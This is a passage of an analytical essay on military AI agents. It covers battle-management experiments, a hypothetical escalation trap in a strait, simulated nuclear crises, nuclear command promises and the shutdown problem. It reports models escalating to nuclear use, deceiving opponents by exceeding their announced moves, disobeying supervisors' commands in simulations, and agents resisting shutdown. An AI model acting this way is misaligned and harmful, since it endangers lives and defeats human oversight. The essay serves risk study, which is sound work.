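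Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favorable, official account. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to some 20 problems in an hour. It also describes a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have been valid more than 90% of the time with one adjustment. At a 70% rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. An officer does not need to read all of them, but somebody has to check that the few on the short list are sound, and subtle errors take the most expertise to catch.

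The third experiment, in September 2025, required plans across several domains for problems such as protecting a disabled, drifting warship. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes per course of action, and evaluators judged 48% of their plans viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were judged viable.

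The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because 97% is the score of the best tool while 48% is the figure for the human crews in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The data were unclassified approximations of what crews normally use. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, and the company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all of it for its software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The organisers added weather by hand because the simulation could not handle it fully, so the result is weak evidence of whether the tools had stopped making the weather mistakes of the previous round.

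Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The DASH tools are therefore closer to narrow components than to general-purpose agents, and Ohlund expects them to become small services inside a larger system. The latest experiment used government-owned software that lets rival companies' tools run side by side (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Edwards gives no figures for the quality of the plans. A general-purpose agent would connect the 13 steps and repeat them every day for weeks, which the published DASH results do not cover.

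### Four weeks in the strait

Matching weapons to targets has a simple mathematical form. Let x_ij be 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise, let p_ij be the chance that the weapon destroys the target, and let v_j be the target's value. The software looks for the assignment with the largest total of v_j × p_ij × x_ij, using each weapon at most once. It can search far more combinations than a person could, but officers supply the target values. It cannot determine that a target is not worth attacking, or that the navy should be clearing mines instead.

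An agent with a month-long goal has to work out those values for itself. It chooses intermediate aims, drops them when things change, and commits forces a little at a time. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the navy defending the strait starts with 240 interceptors, and a resupply ship takes eight days to arrive. Officers approve each day's plan and must separately approve any strike ashore.

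| Days | Aim the agent chooses | What officers approve | Interceptors left | Cost of calling it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Find the launchers on the coast | Decoy convoys that draw fire | 212 | Nothing, since the warships are out of range |
| 8–14 | Clear a channel near the shore, after a mine damages a tanker | Two destroyers move inshore to protect the minesweepers | 156 | One day's withdrawal, using 8 interceptors |
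| 15–21 | Get more tankers through each day | Eighteen tankers wait at an anchorage inside the strait | 58 | Four days' withdrawal, using 56 |
| 22 | Save interceptors | The agent requests strikes on the launchers | 44 | More interceptors than the navy has |

By the third week the navy is using 14 interceptors a day. On the evening of day 21 it still has enough to escort everyone out, with two interceptors to spare, but by the next evening it has too few, although no order on either day concerned withdrawal. The stock will run out on day 26, but even a resupply ship that left on day 21 would not arrive until day 29. The agent now offers a choice between bombing the neighbour's mainland and leaving the tankers undefended.

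An officer still makes that choice, so weapons access has not changed. But a government that would have rejected bombing the mainland on day 1 now has to decide within hours whether to do it, with ships at risk. If the neighbour has a nuclear-armed ally, this could be a first step towards catastrophe, though several other things would also have to go wrong.

Every daily plan in the table could have passed the DASH test for viability and tactical validity. The problem is in the sequence of plans, so an experiment that scores them one at a time cannot detect it.

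Human staffs have made this kind of mistake without any software. The United States first sent military advisers to Vietnam, then built up to more than half a million troops through a series of limited increases. Sahoo was therefore right to list small commitments that become irreversible as having limited precedent in his table of failures. The agent takes over calculations that a human supply officer would do. That officer would see interceptor use rising in week two and could object to the anchorage. The agent can do the same arithmetic, but its goal is an open strait with few losses, and nobody told it to preserve the option of leaving.

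That omission is easy to fix once somebody thinks of it. The commander could order the agent to state every day what would be lost by withdrawing, and it would probably do so more reliably than tired officers. Ohlund said of the DASH tools, "The computer does not forget." It is harder to deal with constraints that no one thought to write down because a human staff would have taken them for granted.

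### How long a task current models can handle

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, publishes the best-known estimates of time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly software work, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The main time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

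METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

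A campaign takes much more work than that. One officer working eight hours a day for thirty days does 240 hours of work, which is about 3.9 doublings beyond the 16-hour mark. In the January figures, the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, while in May the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four months. At four months per doubling, models would reach 240 hours in about 16 months. A staff of fifty does 12,000 hours of work in the same thirty days, and reaching that would take about 9.6 doublings, or a little over three years. These estimates assume that the trend continues, and they are for a 50% success rate, which is far too low for running a war.

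Software tasks are also weak evidence about war. A programmer can usually test code within minutes and try again, while a commander may wait weeks to learn whether a decoy fooled anyone and cannot repeat the operation. No enemy rewrites a coding task to mislead the person solving it, whereas the neighbour in the strait will build fake launchers as soon as it notices that somebody is hunting for real ones. Developers can produce enormous numbers of coding problems for training, but major naval wars are rare and differ from one another, and governments keep many of the records secret. Agents could also do better at military planning than METR's numbers suggest, since staff officers spend a lot of time passing documents between offices, which an agent might not need to do.

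Reliability over many steps is another gap. If 97% of daily plans were viable and failures were independent, the chance of thirty good plans in a row would be 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. By the same calculation, human crews, at 48%, would have almost no chance, yet human staffs do run month-long campaigns because they notice bad plans and fix them before much depends on them. Success therefore depends heavily on how quickly a system catches its own errors, which neither METR's horizons nor the DASH scores measure directly.

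The agent in the strait made a fresh plan each day, carrying over only the goal and the state of the forces. Each plan might take a skilled officer a few hours, so the trap could arise without an agent that can do 240 hours of work in one go. Agents could therefore become good enough to run a campaign day by day well before they can foresee where it is heading, and that period may be the most dangerous.

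### The argument that AI cannot command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023) that longer horizons would not help, because commanding is a different kind of activity from anything AI does. They describe machine learning as a form of induction, which finds patterns in many past cases and applies them to the next one. Commanders, they argue, need abduction, which means reasoning from a few odd clues to the explanation that best accounts for them. Petrov's reading of the 1983 alarm is an example, since he had no record of previous American first strikes to generalise from.

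Hunter and Bowen also argue that war is unlike the games at which AI has beaten champions. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win, whereas in war an enemy can do something that nobody had considered possible, and political leaders decide what counts as winning and sometimes change their minds halfway through. Hunter and Bowen regard the popular picture of an AI general as kitsch, because making fast tactical choices is not the same as commanding. They do not object to AI in bounded military tasks.

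Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, take a less absolute position in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easy, but that a decision also needs data to predict from and judgement about which outcomes matter. Both become more valuable when prediction is easy. Automation works where data are plentiful and everyone agrees on the aim, as in much of logistics and administration, but it works badly in strategy and command, where data are poor and the aims are in dispute. Enemies will therefore try to corrupt the data and confuse the people making the judgements. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war.

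*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps' university, draws a similar lesson from the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the war, measured progress by counting enemy dead, and the count rose while the war went badly. An agent that sets intermediate aims needs a measure for each of them. In the strait, it might count destroyed launchers, and that count could rise every day without any more tankers getting through.

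Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, raises a technical objection. According to Washington Technology's summary, he argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This limit matters less for planning agents than for chatbots, because an agent can hand a hard calculation to a simulator or an optimiser. It still applies to the parts of a plan that only the language model handles, such as deciding what to simulate.

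Recent results weaken Hunter and Bowen's argument more than Goldfarb and Lindsay's. Language models now propose explanations for unfamiliar puzzles. A navy needs to know how often those explanations are right, whether or not producing them counts as true abduction. The third DASH experiment also weakens the idea that unfamiliar problems are especially hard for machines, since the problems were new to both the tools and the crews, and the crews did worse. But the briefing contained most of what the participants needed, and the published accounts mention no attempt to deceive the tools. Hunter and Bowen's claim about war as an open contest has not been refuted, mostly because no one has tested it.

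The same experiment fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory well, since the winning tool had the best-prepared data and officers supplied the commander's intent. But the theory only describes where AI is useful, and commanders can still use it elsewhere. A commander who tells an agent to keep the strait open, and lets it set the weekly aims, has handed over much of the judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay think should stay with people. Enthusiasts would welcome this. *Beyond Linear Planning*, also from the Marine Corps' university, predicts that systems of many agents will bring a paradigm shift in how officers think about military operations.

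If the sceptics are right, an agent in charge of a campaign will fail more often than its test scores suggest, which raises f_g in the earlier formula. Their doubts reduce the risk only if armed forces share them and don't put agents in charge of campaigns.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. The report, which an analyst had written with the help of AI, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

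Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

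CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and other coverage repeats it. The Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Chinese state-run newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), noted that nobody had identified the ship. It also reported that many Chinese internet users thought the Americans were blaming AI for an old weakness, and that they pointed to the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and to the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan.

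Those commenters have a point, because people were wrong about the Sudanese factory without using a chatbot. A narrow system could also have made the first mistake here. A classifier trained to flag suspicious cargo would sometimes flag harmless machine parts, much as the Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missiles.

The second use of AI is where generality mattered. A cargo classifier produces a label and a score, and an officer who sees a score of 0.7 knows that a machine produced it and that it may be wrong. A general model can also write up the finding as an official report, in the form that commanders are used to trusting. The write-up made the error more persuasive to the commanders but added no evidence for it.

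But on CNN's account, the chatbot had no continuing goal and chose no intermediate aims. People decided to circulate the report, prepare the boarding and launch the aircraft. The story includes none of the behaviour in the strait example, so it is poor evidence for the special dangers of long-horizon planning. It is better evidence that officers will act on a general model's output in a dangerous situation, as they would also have to do before a planning agent could cause any harm.

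An agent that constantly scans operational systems might have checked the manifest against the ship's previous voyages and dropped the idea. Or it might have taken the false identification as fact, worked out which forces could reach the ship, and within seconds sent a commander three ways to board it. All three options would share the same error, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Officials were able to stop the boarding because they had a report to question and some time to question it before the operation. Faster options leave less time for this. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the systems told CNN the government has no single standard for checking information that AI produces. Another source complained that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

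## Strategy across domains: simulated nuclear crises and human control of nuclear use

Boarding the Chinese ship would have been a naval operation, but its worst consequences could have been diplomatic or even nuclear. An agent planning strategy across domains would have to weigh naval, diplomatic and nuclear considerations together, including whether to bring nuclear weapons into the dispute. Most public evidence about how language models make such choices comes from simulated crises.

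### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had language models act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while Beta has more army divisions (140 to 16).

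A turn goes like this:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do, and separately chooses what it will actually do. The two need not match.
4. The program reveals both actions at once. Territory shifts toward the side that chose the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between them.
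5. If an action involves nuclear weapons, there is a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that makes it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was one.

A side that gets five points ahead on territory wins outright. The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they were before the crisis. Another 11 run from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten involve nuclear weapons, starting with a public warning and ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see a description of each action but not its numerical score.

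Every game included nuclear warnings. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne counts as using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for all 40 turns. In 16 games, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack on the other's cities. The nuclear columns in the table give shares of the 14 times each model played a side, and the last two columns exclude a model's games against itself.

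| Model | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached strategic nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat high because they appear to include every action at or above that rung of the ladder. Two of the higher rungs are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without firing anything. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases occurred when an accident turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack.

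Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. After tactical nuclear use, they did so even less often, 18% of the time in one of Payne's counts and 14% in another.

### Deadlines and the missing concessions

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 changed the most, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. In a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

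In another game, GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out for most of the first 18 turns. Gemini concluded that the threats were bluffs and predicted a conventional offensive. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident escalated the strikes to strategic nuclear war.

An army that tested a model only in open-ended scenarios could therefore think it much more restrained than it is. But the games with deadlines also differed in other ways, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the deadlines. In one scenario, the model reads that the enemy may be about to launch and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, it reads that all options must be considered. The mineral race is better evidence for the effect of deadlines,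 because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in it even though the scenario's description never mentions them.

Across about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but their mildest action was to return their forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

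The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. Territory moves toward the side that escalates more, so conceding loses territory and surrendering loses the game. Threatening cities also gains little territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which gives both sides a reason to use one. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the game cannot score a bargain that leaves both sides better off, such as the one Khrushchev and Kennedy made in 1962. Khrushchev removed the Soviet missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

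Still, the rules did not determine everything the models did. The models could not see the scores attached to each action, and GPT-5.2 repeatedly lost games that had no deadline while staying below nuclear use. The rules explain the lack of concessions better than they explain the differences between models.

### The same question five times

In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which also supplies the Pentagon's Thunderforge agents, published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test in which the models face no opponent. It uses 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76, a country decides how far to escalate a crisis. The rest concern arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and what to do about another country's nuclear programme. The team varied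 the country and added sentences that increased the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. It put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM-4.7, also Chinese. A model choosing at random would have picked one 40% of the time. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

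Part of the gap between that figure and the 95% of simulated crises that reached the level of nuclear use is that the first is per answer and the second is per game. An average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. This is only a rough guide because choices in a crisis are not independent, but a choice that is rare in any one answer can become likely over a long crisis.

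Nuclear use also made up a larger share of choices in the games than in the benchmark. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model acted at or above the level of tactical use and the game continued. Each game's final turn could add at most two more, so between 28 and 70 of about 658 choices (4% to 11%) reached that level. GPT-5.2 appears in both studies, so the use of different models cannot fully explain the gap. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear answers in the benchmark by only 4.2 percentage points. Losing a game as the deadline approached had a much bigger effect.

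The answers also varied between runs. All five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24% of prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from the team running the models at a setting that allows considerable randomness. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, so consistency alone does not show that a model is safe.

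The country being advised affected the answers more than the wording did. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model was advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

The most awkward result for an agent that works across domains may be that restraint in one kind of decision did not predict restraint in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini was the model that most often chose not to escalate, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. An armed force that tested only an agent's crisis behaviour would still know little about how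 it would handle the arms control negotiations that might prevent a crisis.

### Earlier wargames and an attempt to reduce escalation

In a 2024 war simulation, Rivera and colleagues put a language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, including peace talks and nuclear attack. All five models they tried tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The worst was a version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones.

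Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their decisions shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the studies' main value now is historical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not remove them.

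Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether ordinary users could make the models escalate less. They reran part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model with little safety training. They chose it as a hard test because they expected it to escalate readily. In some runs they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In others they left the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

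| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asking the model to balance its aims against unwanted enemy responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from roughly six across ten games to none. Ten games are too few to show that the danger is gone. Even if one game in four still included a nuclear action, ten games would include none about 6% of the time. The countries also kept escalating, but more slowly.

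Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate depends partly on how people set it up, but they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took its territory. A commander whose agent kept losing exercises might delete the instruction that made it cautious. And if 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, an officer's urgent description of a crisis could presumably make it more aggressive.

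### Fixed menus, old models and few humans

Each of these tests gives the model a fixed list of options, which can produce some of the behaviour the test measures. The benchmark has one option for restraint and four for threats or force. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms control answers, they proposed cooperating under conditions. A real diplomat would start from such proposals, but the original options did not include them. In most cases, though, at least one of two reviewers matched the model's alternative to the answer it had usually given before, so the fixed options distorted the results but did not make them worthless.

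Developers have also released newer models since the three in the crisis game, and the finding may not carry over to them. A better model might find a settlement that GPT-5.2 missed, but it might also be better at bluffing. The result from Xu and colleagues is a reason not to assume that greater capability alone will fix the problem.

There is even less evidence on how models compare with people. Neither the crisis game nor the benchmark had human participants, so nobody knows how often generals or students would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne points out that this record may reflect luck as well as a taboo. Surveys give some reason to doubt the taboo. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians if they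 believed it would save 20,000 American soldiers. People may also play a wargame to win because they know nobody will die, and a model might do the same if it recognises the situation as a game.

These weaknesses make the percentages poor estimates of what a military agent would do, but the direction of some results is more useful. The same model can look restrained in one setup and reckless in another, which is a problem for any army that wants to certify an agent before an unforeseeable crisis.

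### What generality adds, and what Perimeter did without it

In the strait, a general-purpose agent could suggest that an ally put its nuclear forces on alert to frighten the neighbour into stopping its missile attacks, which none of the navy's narrow components could do. The agent can compare a nuclear alert with sanctions, a ceasefire offer or an air strike, and treat it as one more way to keep the tankers moving.

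A general-purpose agent can also use its statements to deceive an opponent about its military moves. In Payne's simulations, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels, it went beyond its announcement in 60% to 70% of cases, and its opponents never adjusted. This tactic requires a system to connect a statement it makes now with a military move several turns later. It won games, but in a real crisis it would make it harder for the two sides to believe each other when they tried to stop.

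Generality can also help. In the scenario about an imminent enemy launch, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its reasoning was close to Petrov's in 1983. Gemini received the same kind of warning in another game and chose strategic nuclear war on turn four.

Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand, could have helped to start all-out nuclear retaliation even though it had no general intelligence. It entered service in 1985, and Soviet officers later described how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on. Sensors would then look for the light, radiation and shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch passed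 to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a version without a crew, but the leadership rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

Perimeter's rule is a few conditions joined by "and". A mistaken launch by such a system would almost certainly be a catastrophe, so c_n in the earlier formula is close to 1. If Russia replaced the rule with a general-purpose agent and kept the same sensors, crew and missiles, c_g would also be close to 1, and the added risk would depend only on which system failed more often. The rule's advantages are that engineers can inspect it in advance and an enemy cannot persuade it to act differently. An agent might notice that an earthquake had set off the sensors, but it could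 also misread a situation that the rule would have handled correctly.

Perimeter could not start a crisis because it would act only after nuclear explosions. It may even have made a crisis less dangerous, since leaders who trust that retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But a general-purpose agent that drafts diplomatic messages and plans air strikes can take part in a crisis from the first protest. Generality therefore matters most in the steps that lead to nuclear war, and much less in the final order to launch.

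Governments could still want more automation in the final steps toward nuclear use. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. Jensen and colleagues, who rely on a list from the Arms Control Association, name the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its arsenal, and North Korea.

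In a 2022 United Nations working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. This promise is broad because it covers the information behind a decision. But Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the working paper does not mention AI. An analyst reading an AI-written summary and passing it on would arguably count as human involvement.

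The November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addresses AI, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and is not binding. The draft of an American declaration on military AI included language like that of the 2022 paper, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

Perimeter, as its officers described it, might well have satisfied a promise that a human would make the final decision, because the crew in the bunker made it. The machine would have decided only whether the crew received the authority. A promise about nuclear use also does not cover nuclear threats, which language models recommended far more often than nuclear use in the benchmark, or conventional attacks on another country's nuclear forces.

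### Influence without launch access

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting commanders across all domains includes integrating nuclear command and control.

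An agent with no access to launch systems could therefore affect a nuclear decision by changing what leaders believe. Suppose one agent summarises radar reports and intercepted messages for a military headquarters. An enemy disperses its mobile missiles during an exercise, and the agent mistakes this for preparations to attack. A second agent then uses the summary to write a threat assessment. The president's advisers see two documents that agree, and may not know that AI wrote either of them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That would have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, where a standard intelligence format hid how the analyst had produced the claim.

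Disclosure helps less if there is no time to act on it. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI could speed up operations until leaders feel forced to approve responses before they understand the situation.

The agent could also influence which options a commander considers. In the benchmark, about 10% of answers were nuclear threats or strikes when the model was advising the United States. If an agent drafted three plans independently at that rate, there would be about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one included a nuclear threat or strike. The benchmark's scenarios are all serious crises, so the rate would be far lower in ordinary planning. But a commander who kept seeing nuclear threats among the options might come to regard them as normal, and Jensen and colleagues worry that decision-support tools could add to an existing trend in that direction.

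The most direct route is through conventional operations, such as the cyber operation against coastal radars that also give warning of a nuclear attack. The agent might not know about the radars' second role, because governments keep such facts secret even from most of their own officers. An agent hunting a submarine that threatens tankers could also end up following one that carries nuclear missiles. An officer would approve each operation, and nobody would have broken a promise about human control of nuclear use.

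Human planners can make this mistake too. In 1982 the political scientist Barry Posen warned that NATO's conventional naval plans for northern Europe could threaten Soviet nuclear submarines and provoke a nuclear response. But a staff usually includes people whose job is to think about nuclear escalation, and replacing much of the staff with an agent may leave them out of the planning.

One safeguard would be a narrow program that checks every plan against a list of nuclear-related targets and blocks any plan that would affect them. This would stop the cyber operation against the radars if the radars were on the list. It would not protect targets whose nuclear connection the planners had not discovered, or stop an agent that found another way to blind the same radars, such as cutting their power.

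Shanahan expects it to be far harder to enforce prohibitions on advanced agents than to direct them toward particular tasks. One reason to agree is that, according to Fujimoto and Benz, models in some of the simulations by Xu and colleagues disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

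## Whether agents stop when told: the shutdown experiments

An officer who sees an agent going wrong will try to stop it, and many failures stay small if the agent then stops. In the strait, an order to halt on day 15, when the tankers began to gather at their anchorage, could have kept the navy out of the trap that closed a week later. Shutdown resistance would therefore mainly raise c_g, the chance that an agent's failure becomes a catastrophe.

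### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is a useful step toward almost any goal, so a machine might resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

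The agent in the strait scores plans by how many tankers it estimates will get through in thirty days. It gives a plan a lower score if officers would halt it on day 12 than if they would let it finish. A step that makes a halt less likely therefore raises the score, and an agent that considers only the score will take that step.

The navy's detection system has no such reason to avoid shutdown. Its developers trained it only to label each contact correctly. Switching it off between two images doesn't make its labels less accurate, and its task doesn't require it to compare what happens if it keeps running with what happens if it is shut down.

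An agent has a reason to avoid being halted when its goal extends past the halt, and even very simple, narrow systems can have such a goal. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues with small programs that collect coins on a grid. Programs trained in the standard way often learn to press a button that makes the game last longer, because a longer game has more coins in it. These programs can only press the button that their designers put on the grid, but a general-purpose agent that reads the staff's messages and writes its own code may affect whether it keeps running by means nobody anticipated.

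### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the coffee argument into a small mathematical game and found a condition under which it fails. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

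Suppose the human judges well, allowing the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. Averaging over the robot's beliefs, which is what E means here, the three choices are worth:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: E[max(U, 0)]

Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as the average of either, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring to the human is strictly better, because the human knows which it is.

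An agent gains from deferring to a human only if the human's decision carries information about the action's value. If the human allows the action with some fixed probability p whatever it is worth, deferring yields p × E[U], which never beats the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. They also think it would be irresponsible to give a toddler a big red off switch in a driverless car taking the child to preschool.

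Real overseers fall between the expert and the toddler. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

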